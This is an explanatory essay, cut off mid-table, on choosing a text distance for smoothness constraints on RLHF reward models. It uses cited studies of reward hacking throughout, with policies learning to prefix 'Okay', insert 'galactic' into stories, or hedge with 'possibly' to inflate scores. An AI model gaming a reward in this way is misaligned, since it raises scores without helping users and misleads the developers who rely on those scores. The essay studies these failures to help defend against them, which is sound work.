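# Which distance between texts a reward-model smoothness constraint should respect

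## What a smoothness constraint on a reward model says

A reward model is a learned function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a numerical score meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train language models to produce responses that score highly, and they also use reward models to choose among several finished answers. A smoothness constraint, or Lipschitz constraint, requires the reward model to give similar scores to texts that are close together. It is meant to stop a language model from getting a much better score through a trivial change of wording. Closeness between texts has no settled definition, so someone must first choose a distance, and the obvious choices give different sets of neighbouring texts.

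### Training a reward model and using it

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. A person, or another language model standing in for one, sees a prompt with two responses and marks one of them, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual construction: take an existing language model, add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, and adjust the result to minimise this loss, averaged over the pairs:

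loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which treats σ of the score gap as the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second. With a gap of 0, the judge is equally likely to prefer either response. With a gap of 1, the judge prefers the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. The loss depends only on gaps, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. A Lipschitz constraint also applies to gaps, so we can convert any gap it allows into the rate at which judges would prefer one text to its neighbour.

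The language model under training is the policy. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the update makes responses above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Many recipes also charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

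average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and τ sets the price of moving. Best-of-n sampling skips training altogether: it draws n responses from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest score. In both uses the competing responses come from one policy and answer one prompt, so they often resemble each other, and it matters a good deal how a reward model behaves on near-identical texts.

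### Reward hacking

Developers care about the true utility u(x, y), the quality that the reward model is meant to measure and that nobody can observe directly. Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising u. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why accuracy on the preference data offers limited protection against it. The learned score may match u well on average, but training moves the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, which include ones the reward model overrates. Many of these overrated responses are rare in the preference data or missing from it. Best-of-n has the same problem, and Liu and colleagues note that a larger n may make it worse, since more draws give more chances to hit an error. Lambert gives the examples of wordy, confident answers that help no more than plain ones and the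 repetition of rare strings that happen to raise the score.

In mathematics and coding, automatic checks have largely replaced reward models trained on preferences. These reward models are still used where no program can verify an answer, and the models trained against them still learn to exploit them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps against one reward model for clinical counselling and another for short stories. The reward scores kept rising, but scores on external benchmarks, which they used to estimate true quality, did not. Counselling peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, while story writing fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly all the stories contained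 the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Retraining the reward model on the bad habits they had found did not prevent the hacking.

A smoothness constraint would probably affect these two habits very differently. Putting "Okay" in front of a reply is a tiny change that leaves the advice as it was, so almost any sensible constraint would limit how much it could raise the reward. Moving every story into space changes the whole text. The galactic story and the story the prompt called for are far apart under most measures of distance, so a constraint on nearby texts would still allow a large difference between their rewards.

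### The constraint itself

The textbook definition concerns functions of vectors. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state it, a function is Lipschitz continuous if the distance between two outputs never exceeds a fixed constant times the distance between the two inputs, with a norm (a measure of a vector's length) supplying both distances. For a reward model the output is a single number, and the inputs are texts, so a chosen text distance d takes the place of the input norm:

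|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| ≤ L · d(y, y′) for every prompt x and all responses y, y′

The prompt stays the same on both sides, and it is common to drop it and write r(y). The bound L is the largest change in reward that the constraint allows per unit of distance. The constraint must hold for all pairs of texts, so a single pair breaks it if the rewards differ by more than L times the distance between the texts. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes Lipschitz continuity as a measure of worst-case sensitivity.

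The distance d is a metric if it meets these conditions:

- d(y, y′) = 0 exactly when y and y′ are the same text
- d(y, y′) = d(y′, y)
- d(y, y″) ≤ d(y, y′) + d(y′, y″), the triangle inequality

A pseudometric relaxes the first condition by allowing two different texts, such as paraphrases, to be at distance zero from each other, though every text is still at distance zero from itself. If text length is bounded, there are only finitely many texts, so under a metric every reward model satisfies the constraint for some L, perhaps a very large one, and the only question is how small L can be. Under a pseudometric, a reward model that gives different scores to two texts at distance zero violates the constraint for every L.

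If y′ is a rewrite of y with the same true utility, any rise in score from y to y′ is unearned, and the constraint limits that rise to L · d(y, y′). *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) shows why such a limit is desirable. A top-ranked reward model on a standard benchmark reversed its preference between two responses after a change of a few words that preserved the meaning. In that benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct solutions always presented their final answer in one format and the wrong solutions in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, a reward model's accuracy in ranking the pairs could fall from more than 95% to 73%.

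Satisfying the constraint does not make a reward model accurate. A model that gives every text the same score satisfies it with L = 0. Halving every score also halves L, but best-of-n still returns the same response. The original form of GRPO cancels the halving too, because it divides by the spread of scores within the group (Baldo and colleagues leave that division out). So a small L helps only if the constraint shrinks unearned score gaps more than earned ones, which depends on the distance d.

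### When policy and reward model change in turn

The case for a constraint looks strongest when developers update the policy and the reward model alternately. Suppose the policy has learned to open with "Okay", the developers notice, and the next reward model gives such replies lower scores. Without a constraint, that model may still give a high score to the same reply opening with "Alright", so the policy can switch openings and keep its high reward. A constraint limits the "Alright" reply's score to at most L · d above the "Okay" reply's lowered score, and it limits the scores of other nearby replies in the same way.

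Alternating between retraining the reward model and optimising the policy reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they gathered fresh preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth under every design they tried. The models were small, and a larger reward model stood in for human judges. Newer systems alternate on a schedule that depends on the state of training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes one that switches to improving its grading criteria when rewards saturate and returns to the policy when that improvement levels off. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of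 Large Models*, warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared blind spots. A smoothness constraint won't fix this if the blind spot covers a whole region of similar texts, because the wrong scores there can still vary smoothly.

The most direct evidence that smoothness matters when the reward keeps changing comes from outside language models. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied agents that learn to copy an expert's behaviour while the reward function is still being trained to tell the agent from the expert. In their experiments, the method learned nothing useful unless they held the reward to a local Lipschitz constraint. *On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness* (2021) adds a theoretical argument that, under certain conditions, smoothness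 in such a reward carries over to the policy trained on it. An explicit constraint is probably not strictly necessary, however. Blondé and colleagues report that a much larger study, with more than 500,000 trained agents, found that ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay could often do as well. They answer that these regularisers also encourage smoothness, but less explicitly.

In that work the inputs are vectors of real numbers, which have a standard distance between them. The same is true when researchers smooth a training loss with respect to a model's parameters, as in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). When a reward model's inputs are texts, there is no such standard distance between them.

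### Why text has no ready-made distance

An image is a grid of brightness values, so we can subtract one image from another of the same size and measure the difference. If the difference is small enough, we can be fairly confident that people won't see it.

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, but the number is only a label, so tokens 512 and 513 may be unrelated. A word also cannot change by one per cent, because there is no token between "safe" and "unsafe". Two responses rarely have the same number of tokens, so we cannot subtract one from the other position by position. One extra word at the start of a response also shifts everything after it, so comparing by position shows differences almost everywhere.

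Inside the model, text is represented by vectors, which can be subtracted. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector called the token's embedding. Later layers mix in the context, and by the end a single vector φ(x, y) can represent the whole prompt and response. In LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues, that vector has 4,096 entries. The reward model's last linear layer multiplies φ by a vector of learned weights η to get the score.

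Every reward model of this design therefore satisfies a Lipschitz constraint without special training. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score gap between two responses is at most ‖η‖ times the distance between their final vectors. Wu and colleagues still found large drops in accuracy among reward models of this general type, which is possible because changing a few words can move the final vector a long way. The score is smooth over final vectors but can still change sharply with wording, so a developer learns very little from being told only that a reward model is Lipschitz.

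There are three main candidates for the distance d. One is an embedding norm, which measures the distance between the vectors that represent tokens or whole texts inside a model. It fits easily into gradient-based training, but it depends on which tokens or texts have nearby vectors in that model.

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Computing it doesn't require a model. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents the first method for computing a Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance, for convolutional text classifiers.

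Two texts are semantically equivalent when they have the same meaning. Setting the distance between such texts to zero turns this relation into a pseudometric. Semantic equivalence comes closest to what people mean by "the same answer", but a person or another model has to judge whether two texts are equivalent.

One small example is enough to show how these distances come apart. A user asks whether they may take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, with warfarin, a blood thinner. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Consider four possible responses:

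- A: "You should not take ibuprofen with warfarin."
- B: "Ibuprofen and warfarin must not be combined."
- C: "You should take ibuprofen with warfarin."
- D: "Ibuprofen and warfarin can be combined."

A and B are both right and are equivalent for this user, while C and D are wrong and could harm a patient who followed either one. Yet A shares most of its wording with C, and B with D.

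## First step: state which texts should score alike and which should not

Of the four answers about ibuprofen and warfarin, A and B deserve the same score and C deserves a much lower one because of their effects on the patient, which can't be judged from the wording alone. The right distance therefore depends on true utility. A developer should start by writing an ignore list of changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as rephrasing a correct warning, and a notice list of changes that should, such as reversing the warning. A good distance is small for changes on the ignore list and large for those on the notice list.

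Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, turned two such lists into training data. For the notice list, they asked a language model to name the attributes that decide quality for a given question, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite an answer so that one attribute got better or worse. They used each rewrite and its original as an ordinary preference pair. For the ignore list, they attached two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer helps the user there, so they labeled the pair a tie and trained the reward model to give each answer about a one-half probability of being preferred. Adding these pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in its safety category by up to 13.2%.

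This method has the advantage that nobody has to name the irrelevant features in advance. It also exposes a problem with any distance computed from two responses alone. A and C must score very differently for the patient on warfarin, but they should tie for a user who asked for the capital of Peru, since neither helps that user. The same pair can belong on either list, depending on the prompt, so a distance that gives it one number will be wrong for one of the two users. It would be better if d also depended on the prompt x.

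### Same meaning, same ranking or equal utility

People who say that two responses should score alike may mean that the responses say the same thing, as A and B do. Others may mean that the responses would both beat or both lose to some rival response, or that they are equally good.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark uses the ranking criterion. It rewrites responses and checks whether the reward model still scores the right one higher. This is a weak criterion for our purpose. Suppose a correct answer scores 10, its rival scores 0, and a harmless rewrite of the correct answer scores 1. The reward model passes because the rewrite still wins, even though a policy could gain nine points by undoing the rewrite. The result also depends on which rival we pick. Requiring the original and the rewrite to get the same result against every possible rival, including themselves, amounts to requiring equal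 utility. If one were better, it would beat the other, which can only tie with itself.

Two texts can be equally good without meaning the same thing. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. "Red" and "green" are equally good replies, but they aren't paraphrases. The benchmark checks whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

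Equal meaning doesn't guarantee equal utility either. If someone asks for a joke and the policy retells a good one flatly, the response keeps the content but isn't as funny. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a ByteDance Seed and M-A-P benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts. The benchmark screens out factual errors, bad grammar and large differences in length, and it includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. The pairs are different texts written for the same prompt, so they don't test paraphrases directly, but they do show that two responses can be equally correct while one is clearly better written.

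Four reward models of the usual kind, which output a single number, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error, so the exact average may be unreliable. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging did better overall, but their accuracy ranged from 50.3% to 81.8% depending on the model and language.

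Srivastava and colleagues put style on the ignore list because they assume that true reward depends only on attributes such as accuracy and relevance, and that style merely correlates with it. This is reasonable for the warfarin question, but ignoring style in a short story would discard most of what the reader wanted. The lists therefore have to be based on utility in the domain at hand, and equal meaning can stand in for equal utility only where style matters little. The same restriction applies to paraphrase training, which pushes the scores of rewrites together.

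### Oversensitivity among equally good answers

Reward models often give very different scores to answers of equal utility. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity and propose to measure it separately from the ability to tell good answers from bad. They assume that u takes whole-number values, so that the responses to a prompt fall into classes of equal quality. They also choose a tolerance ε and treat any smaller gap in reward as a tie. For two responses a and b to the same prompt:

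- discriminative ability is the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b)
- specificity is the probability that |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b)

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Ordinary benchmark accuracy is an average of specificity and discriminative ability, weighted by the shares of equal and unequal pairs. Most benchmarks contain only pairs in which one response is better, so they measure only discriminative ability.

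Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", for which they scored six right answers and two wrong ones with two well-known reward models. These are the scores for seven of the eight:

| Answer | Won in 2019? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
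| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Hsieh and Strýcová won the same final as partners, but Skywork V1 scores them 6.5 points apart. It scores Djokovic 18 points above Farah. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means a judge would prefer "Robert Farah" about once in 65 million comparisons. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM's figures are 58.3% and 18.7%.

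One might hope that a more accurate reward model would not have this problem. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that even perfect ranking is no protection. They write the reward as

r(y) = s · u(y) + c + η(y)

where s is the number of reward points per step of utility, c is a constant, and η is the part of the score that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose η always stays strictly between −s/2 and s/2. If a is better than b, their utilities differ by at least 1, so

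r(a) − r(b) ≥ s + η(a) − η(b) > 0

because two values of η differ by less than s. This reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly. But when a and b are equally good, the gap is η(a) − η(b), which can be nearly as large as a whole step of utility.

A tolerance helps only up to a point. If η is spread evenly over its range and ε is measured in units of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring classes is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). A tolerance of 0.1 gives 99.5% discriminative ability but only 19% specificity. The average of the two measures is highest at ε = 2/3, where it is about 83%. With only two levels of quality, replacing the scores with "above" or "below" a threshold halfway between the levels gives 100% on both measures.

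Specificity depends on the assumption that utility takes whole-number values. If utility varied continuously, exact ties would almost never occur and specificity would have nothing to measure. Viswanathan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences, which is plausible. But judges may see no difference between a first draft and a second, or between the second and a third, and still prefer the first to the third. In that case, the drafts don't divide into classes of equal quality.

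### Merging scores instead of comparing texts

In practice nobody knows where the thresholds lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's instability. They score each response four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units, and measure how much the score varies. For each pair of responses in a batch, they calculate the probability that the two rewards lie within a chosen gap Δ of each other. They then cluster the responses so that every pair within a group meets a minimum probability, and use each group's rank (0, 1, 2 and so on) as the reward for its responses. The extra scoring passes lengthened GRPO training by about 15%.

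They tested the method on the prompts in Malik and colleagues' benchmark that have several right answers. For each prompt, they set the tolerance to a tenth of the spread of scores. The last column gives the share of prompts on which every right answer outscored every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All right answers above all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
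| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Specificity rose for all four models, and so did its average with discriminative ability. Whether the result is better overall depends on how much it matters if a wrong answer gets the same score as a right one. This could happen with the Wimbledon scores. Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 for Skywork V1. Unless the dropout scores vary a great deal, Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh would then form one group, as we want, but Cabal and Farah would be in another group with Sock and Hingis.

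Reinforcement learning gives a more direct test. If all the responses in a GRPO group are equally good, η alone determines which of them become more likely. To see how such a signal affects a policy, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on preference pairs that mostly rewarded following instructions correctly but partly rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". With 20% of the pairs about hedging, the policy first got better at the task, then got worse as it hedged more. On one riddle, it first said the answer was probably a casino and later produced barely coherent strings of "possibly". With the clustered reward, the policy settled on a plain answer and kept its performance on the task.

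They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the four existing reward models, using two KL penalty strengths and three runs per setting, and tested the results on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems. Clustering improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses in the other 14. On MATH, the harder mathematics set, the policy scored 47.2% before this training. Under the weaker penalty, training on raw GRM scores lowered this to 39.5%, while training with clustering lowered it only to 45.9%. With ArmoRM, the score fell to 19.1% on raw scores and 38.0% with clustering.

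The count of no losses makes the method look better than some of the averages do. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average MATH score was 51.6% with raw rewards and 33.4% with clustered ones. One of the three clustered runs failed because its policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The difference doesn't count as significant because the standard deviation was 28.3 points. Clustering didn't prevent this failure, but it may not have caused it, since Viswanathan and colleagues saw the same failure with raw rewards.

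This remedy needs no distance between texts because it uses only their scores. It can therefore merge "red" with "green", which no measure of wording or meaning would group together. But if A and B score far apart, the clustering doesn't take into account that B is a rewrite of A and that the gap must be a mistake. It also doesn't make the reward smooth, since a one-word change can still move a response into another group and raise its reward by a full rank. A developer who knows that certain rewrites are harmless therefore still has reason to constrain the scores of neighbouring texts.

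### Why a single radius fails

Such a constraint can cause the opposite error, excessive invariance, in which responses of different utility get the same score. The classic analysis of the two errors, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), compares an image classifier with an oracle, an ideal labeller whose judgement is taken as correct. The classifier is too sensitive if a small change to an image can alter the prediction but not the oracle's label, and too invariant if a small change can alter the oracle's label but not the prediction.

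Developers usually defend a classifier by choosing a radius ε and training it to give one label to everything within ε of each example. Whether this is wise depends on how distance is measured. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class, and misaligned otherwise.

Edit distance, counted in whole words, is misaligned for the warfarin answers. The dangerous answer C is one edit from A, while B, which is as correct as A, is seven edits away. A radius below one word covers no other answer. A radius of one word or more forces A and C to share a label, but the guarantee doesn't cover B until the radius reaches seven. In general, let ε* be the distance from an input to the nearest input of a different class. Under a misaligned distance, some input of the same class may lie farther away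 than ε*. If the radius is below ε*, the classifier may still get that input wrong. If the radius is above ε*, the classifier must give the wrong label to the nearby input of the other class. The second problem is somewhat worse because the error is guaranteed.

Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given an aligned distance, we can take one labelled example from each class and give any new input the label of the nearest example. This nearest-neighbour rule never errs because, by the definition of alignment, an input is closer to the example from its own class than to any of the others. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can set the distance to 0 for inputs with the same predicted label and to 1 for all other pairs. This distance (a pseudometric) is aligned.

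The original evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One published classifier was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy when each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images within that limit, aiming to turn one digit into another. The classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels for the altered images only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it covered changes large enough to turn a 3 into a 5.

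Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same tradeoff in text. They used random synonym swaps to train classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the language model BERT, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym attacks, which succeed when the classifier keeps its old answer despite the swap, rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a related model, it rose from 56% to 67%.

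They then used both lists, pulling the internal vectors of synonym pairs together and pushing those of antonym pairs apart. In the better of two versions, BERT's failure rate was about 26% on synonyms and 34% on antonyms, compared with 37% and 57% under ordinary training. So a notice list can help, though the synonym result was worse than when they trained on synonyms alone. These figures are approximate because an antonym doesn't always change the right answer.

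### From class labels to graded scores

A reward model assigns scores rather than classes, so we should check how much of the lemma still holds when utility comes in degrees. The closest equivalent of an aligned distance would exactly match differences in utility, with d(y, y′) = |u(y) − u(y′)|. If we know that some response y₀ is as bad as possible, then u(y) = u(y₀) + d(y, y₀) for every other response y, so the distance already gives us a perfect reward model.

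We could require only that responses closer in utility are always closer in distance. If utility runs from 0 to 10 and we have a reference response at each whole number, the nearest reference then gives the utility of any new response to within half a point. The lemma holds in both forms. Anyone who could build a fully aligned distance for rewards would not need the constraint.

A Lipschitz constraint needs much less than alignment, however. It allows the right scores if true utility satisfies it, assuming we measure r and u on the same scale. We can easily meet this condition by putting every pair of different texts at distance 1 and setting L to the full range of utility, but the resulting constraint prevents almost no errors. The difficulty is to allow score gaps that reflect real differences in utility while keeping other gaps small.

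Suppose a change from the notice list has true utility gap g and distance δ, and a change from the ignore list has distance δ′. The constraint allows the full gap g only if L is at least g/δ, but it then also allows a gap of at least g · δ′/δ for the change that should be ignored. For the warfarin answers under word-level edit distance, δ is 1 and δ′ is 7, so any L that lets A beat C by the proper amount also lets A and B differ by seven times as much. If we instead require A and B to differ by at most one point, L can be no larger than 1/7, and judges who followed the rewards would choose A over C only about 54% of the time.

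Graded scores soften one of Tramèr and colleagues' conclusions. Their radius forces two inputs to share a label, whereas a Lipschitz constraint forces equal scores only at distance zero. At any positive distance, A can still score slightly above C, and best-of-n will then select A if those are the only two candidates. But if a confident tone can add two points elsewhere in the response, it can outweigh the seventh of a point for getting the medicine right.

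Since no distance we can build will match utility, the useful question is which errors it makes and what the policy will do with them. The training objective with a KL penalty has a known solution, in which the odds of one response over another are

π(y) / π(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · exp((r(y) − r(y′)) / τ)

If the reward model gives A and C the same score, the exponential equals 1 and training leaves their odds unchanged from the starting model. A reward model that is too invariant therefore leaves the starting model's mistakes in place. One that is too sensitive teaches the policy new habits, because with τ = 0.1, an unearned gap of half a point multiplies the odds by about 150. This can do harm even when both responses are equally good, since the policy also learns which feature earned the extra reward. In the hedging experiment, it kept adding "possibly" long after the word had begun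 to make the answers worse.

The starting model therefore affects which error a developer should accept. If the starting model almost never tells patients to combine the two drugs, a reward model that scores A and C alike does limited harm, and the developer can focus mostly on the ignore list. If the starting model gives answer C one time in ten, the distance has to keep A and C well apart, even if the policy can then exploit some harmless changes of wording.

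## How smoothness under one distance translates into another, and when the gap can be exploited

Developers tend to enforce smoothness under whichever distance is easiest to compute, but they want a reward that changes smoothly with meaning or quality. Smoothness under one distance sometimes guarantees smoothness under another, with a different bound L, and sometimes does not. We can tell which from the distances alone, before training a reward model.

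### The conversion rule

Suppose there is a number C such that d₁(y, y′) ≤ C · d₂(y, y′) for every pair of texts, and suppose a reward is L-Lipschitz under d₁, meaning that it satisfies the constraint with bound L. Then

|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ L · d₁(y, y′) ≤ L · C · d₂(y, y′)

so the reward is LC-Lipschitz under d₂. The same reasoning lies behind the composition rule that Luo and colleagues prove for neural networks: if one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants.

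The rule works in one direction only. To get from d₂ back to d₁, we need a separate inequality, d₂ ≤ C′ · d₁. Suppose two texts a and b satisfy d₂(a, b) > K · d₁(a, b), and define the reward r(y) = L · d₂(y, a). By the triangle inequality, this reward is L-Lipschitz under d₂. But between a and b it changes by L · d₂(a, b), which is more than LK · d₁(a, b), so it isn't LK-Lipschitz under d₁. If such a pair exists for every K, then smoothness under d₂ guarantees no bound under d₁.

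The same construction shows that the smallest possible C is the largest value of d₁/d₂ over all pairs of texts. A single pair that is close under the new distance but far apart under the old one therefore makes C large and the converted smoothness bound weak.

### What carries over between embeddings, edits and meaning

A smoothness constraint under a token-embedding distance can be converted into one under edit distance, and vice versa. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare two sequences of vectors with the ERP distance, which works like edit distance but weights edits differently. Substituting one token for another adds the distance between their vectors, and inserting or deleting a token adds the length of its vector. Let M be the larger of the greatest vector length in the embedding table and the greatest distance between two of its vectors. No edit adds more than M, so the ERP distance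 is at most M times the edit distance. Their classifiers take single characters as input, but the same argument holds for tokens.

The edit distance is also bounded by a multiple of the ERP distance, as long as every token has its own non-zero embedding vector. Let m be the smaller of the shortest vector's length and the smallest distance between two vectors. Each edit adds at least m to the ERP distance, so the edit distance is at most the ERP distance divided by m. If each edit adds at least m = 0.1 and at most M = 2, a reward that is 1-Lipschitz under the ERP distance is 2-Lipschitz under the edit distance, and one that is 1-Lipschitz under the edit distance is 10-Lipschitz under the ERP distance.

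A constraint can also measure the distance between vectors that each represent a whole text. If these vectors are rescaled to length 1, no two are more than 2 apart. Different texts are at least one edit apart, so the embedding distance is at most twice the edit distance, and C = 2. This guarantee is weak because it allows a one-word change to move the vector by the maximum distance of 2.

Converting a bound in the other direction, from edits to text embeddings, weakens it much more. Two texts of n words with no word in common are n edits apart, but their vectors are at most 2 apart, so the conversion multiplies the bound by a factor of at least n/2. For 1,000-word responses, that factor is at least 500, so a bound of 0.1 per edit becomes at best a bound of 50 per unit of embedding distance. Specially designed vectors reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Many Flavors of Edit Distance*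 (2024) describes a construction by Ostrovsky and Rabani that turns strings into vectors whose distances match edit distances up to a factor, but that factor also grows with the length of the strings.

If two different texts had exactly the same vector, the factor would be infinite. Such collisions seem to be rare inside language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts give different internal states for almost all parameter settings. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) searched for collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, using prompts cut from 100,000 texts, and found none at full precision or at 8 bits, but a modest number after rounding the internal states to 4 bits. Von Strauss also estimated how far the final vector moves per changed token in the pairs where it moves least, and this distance shrank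 as the prompts got longer. So the factor is probably finite in practice, but it may be too large to be useful for long responses.

A smoothness bound under edit distance implies no bound under semantic distance. The correct warnings A and B have the same meaning, so their semantic distance is zero, but they are seven word edits apart, and no constant C satisfies 7 ≤ C · 0. A bound under embedding distance doesn't imply one under semantic distance either. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that some texts with the same meaning must have different sequences of token vectors, provided that meaning can be expressed in more than one way and the tokens don't all share one vector.

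In the other direction, a finite factor always exists for edit distance. If semantic distance never exceeds D, it is at most D times the edit distance, because different texts are at least one edit apart. For text embeddings, the factor depends on how well the vectors separate texts with different meanings.

Text embeddings often don't separate opposite meanings well. The usual measure of similarity between embeddings is the cosine s, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2s). Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One instruction changed from withholding a study drug from patients with chest tightness to administering it, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.9608, a distance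 of 0.28. If we put these opposite instructions at semantic distance 1, then C, the bound on the ratio of semantic distance to embedding distance, must be at least 3.6. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an even more awkward case, in which negating a long sentence moved its embedding less than a harmless change did. The sentence said that funding "may" be available. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a cosine of 0.96, a distance of 0.28, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, a distance of 0.20. A constraint loose enough to let the negation lower the reward by one point therefore also lets the harmless change lower it by 1.4.

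Frias attributes these results to wording, since people usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction but replace nearly everything to restate it. In Frias's examples, natural reversals shared about 72% of their tokens with the original and faithful rewrites about 6%, and the reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite in all 180 comparisons. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two strongest of nine embedding setups told them apart fairly well, so embeddings carry some information about meaning. The collection had only 80 pairs, written within one project. Still, the comparison without matched word overlap seems the relevant one for a reward model, because a policy can rephrase everything.

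The table lists the factor C for each pair of distances. A reward with bound L under the distance in the left column has bound LC under the distance in the middle column.

| From | To | Factor C |
|---|---|---|
| token embeddings | edits | M |
| edits | token embeddings | 1/m |
| text embeddings of length 1 | edits | at most 2 |
| edits | text embeddings of length 1 | at least n/2 for texts of up to n words |
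| semantic distance, at most D | edits | at most D |
| semantic distance, at most D | token embeddings | at most D/m |
| semantic distance, at most D | text embeddings of length 1 | at most D divided by the smallest distance between texts that differ in meaning |
| edits or token embeddings | semantic distance | none |
| text embeddings | semantic distance | none, unless all equivalent texts share a vector |

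A reward that respects meaning is therefore also Lipschitz under the other distances, though perhaps with a large constant. But a reward that is smooth over wording or embeddings may still score two paraphrases quite differently.

### A smooth reward that prefers the wrong answer

The four answers about ibuprofen and warfarin show how this happens. A and B are the correct warnings, C is A without the "not", and D is B with "must not" changed to "can". Suppose a developer enforces L = 0.1 per word edit, and the reward model scores A at 0, B at 0.7, C at 0 and D at 0.5.

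| Pair | Word edits | Largest gap allowed | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
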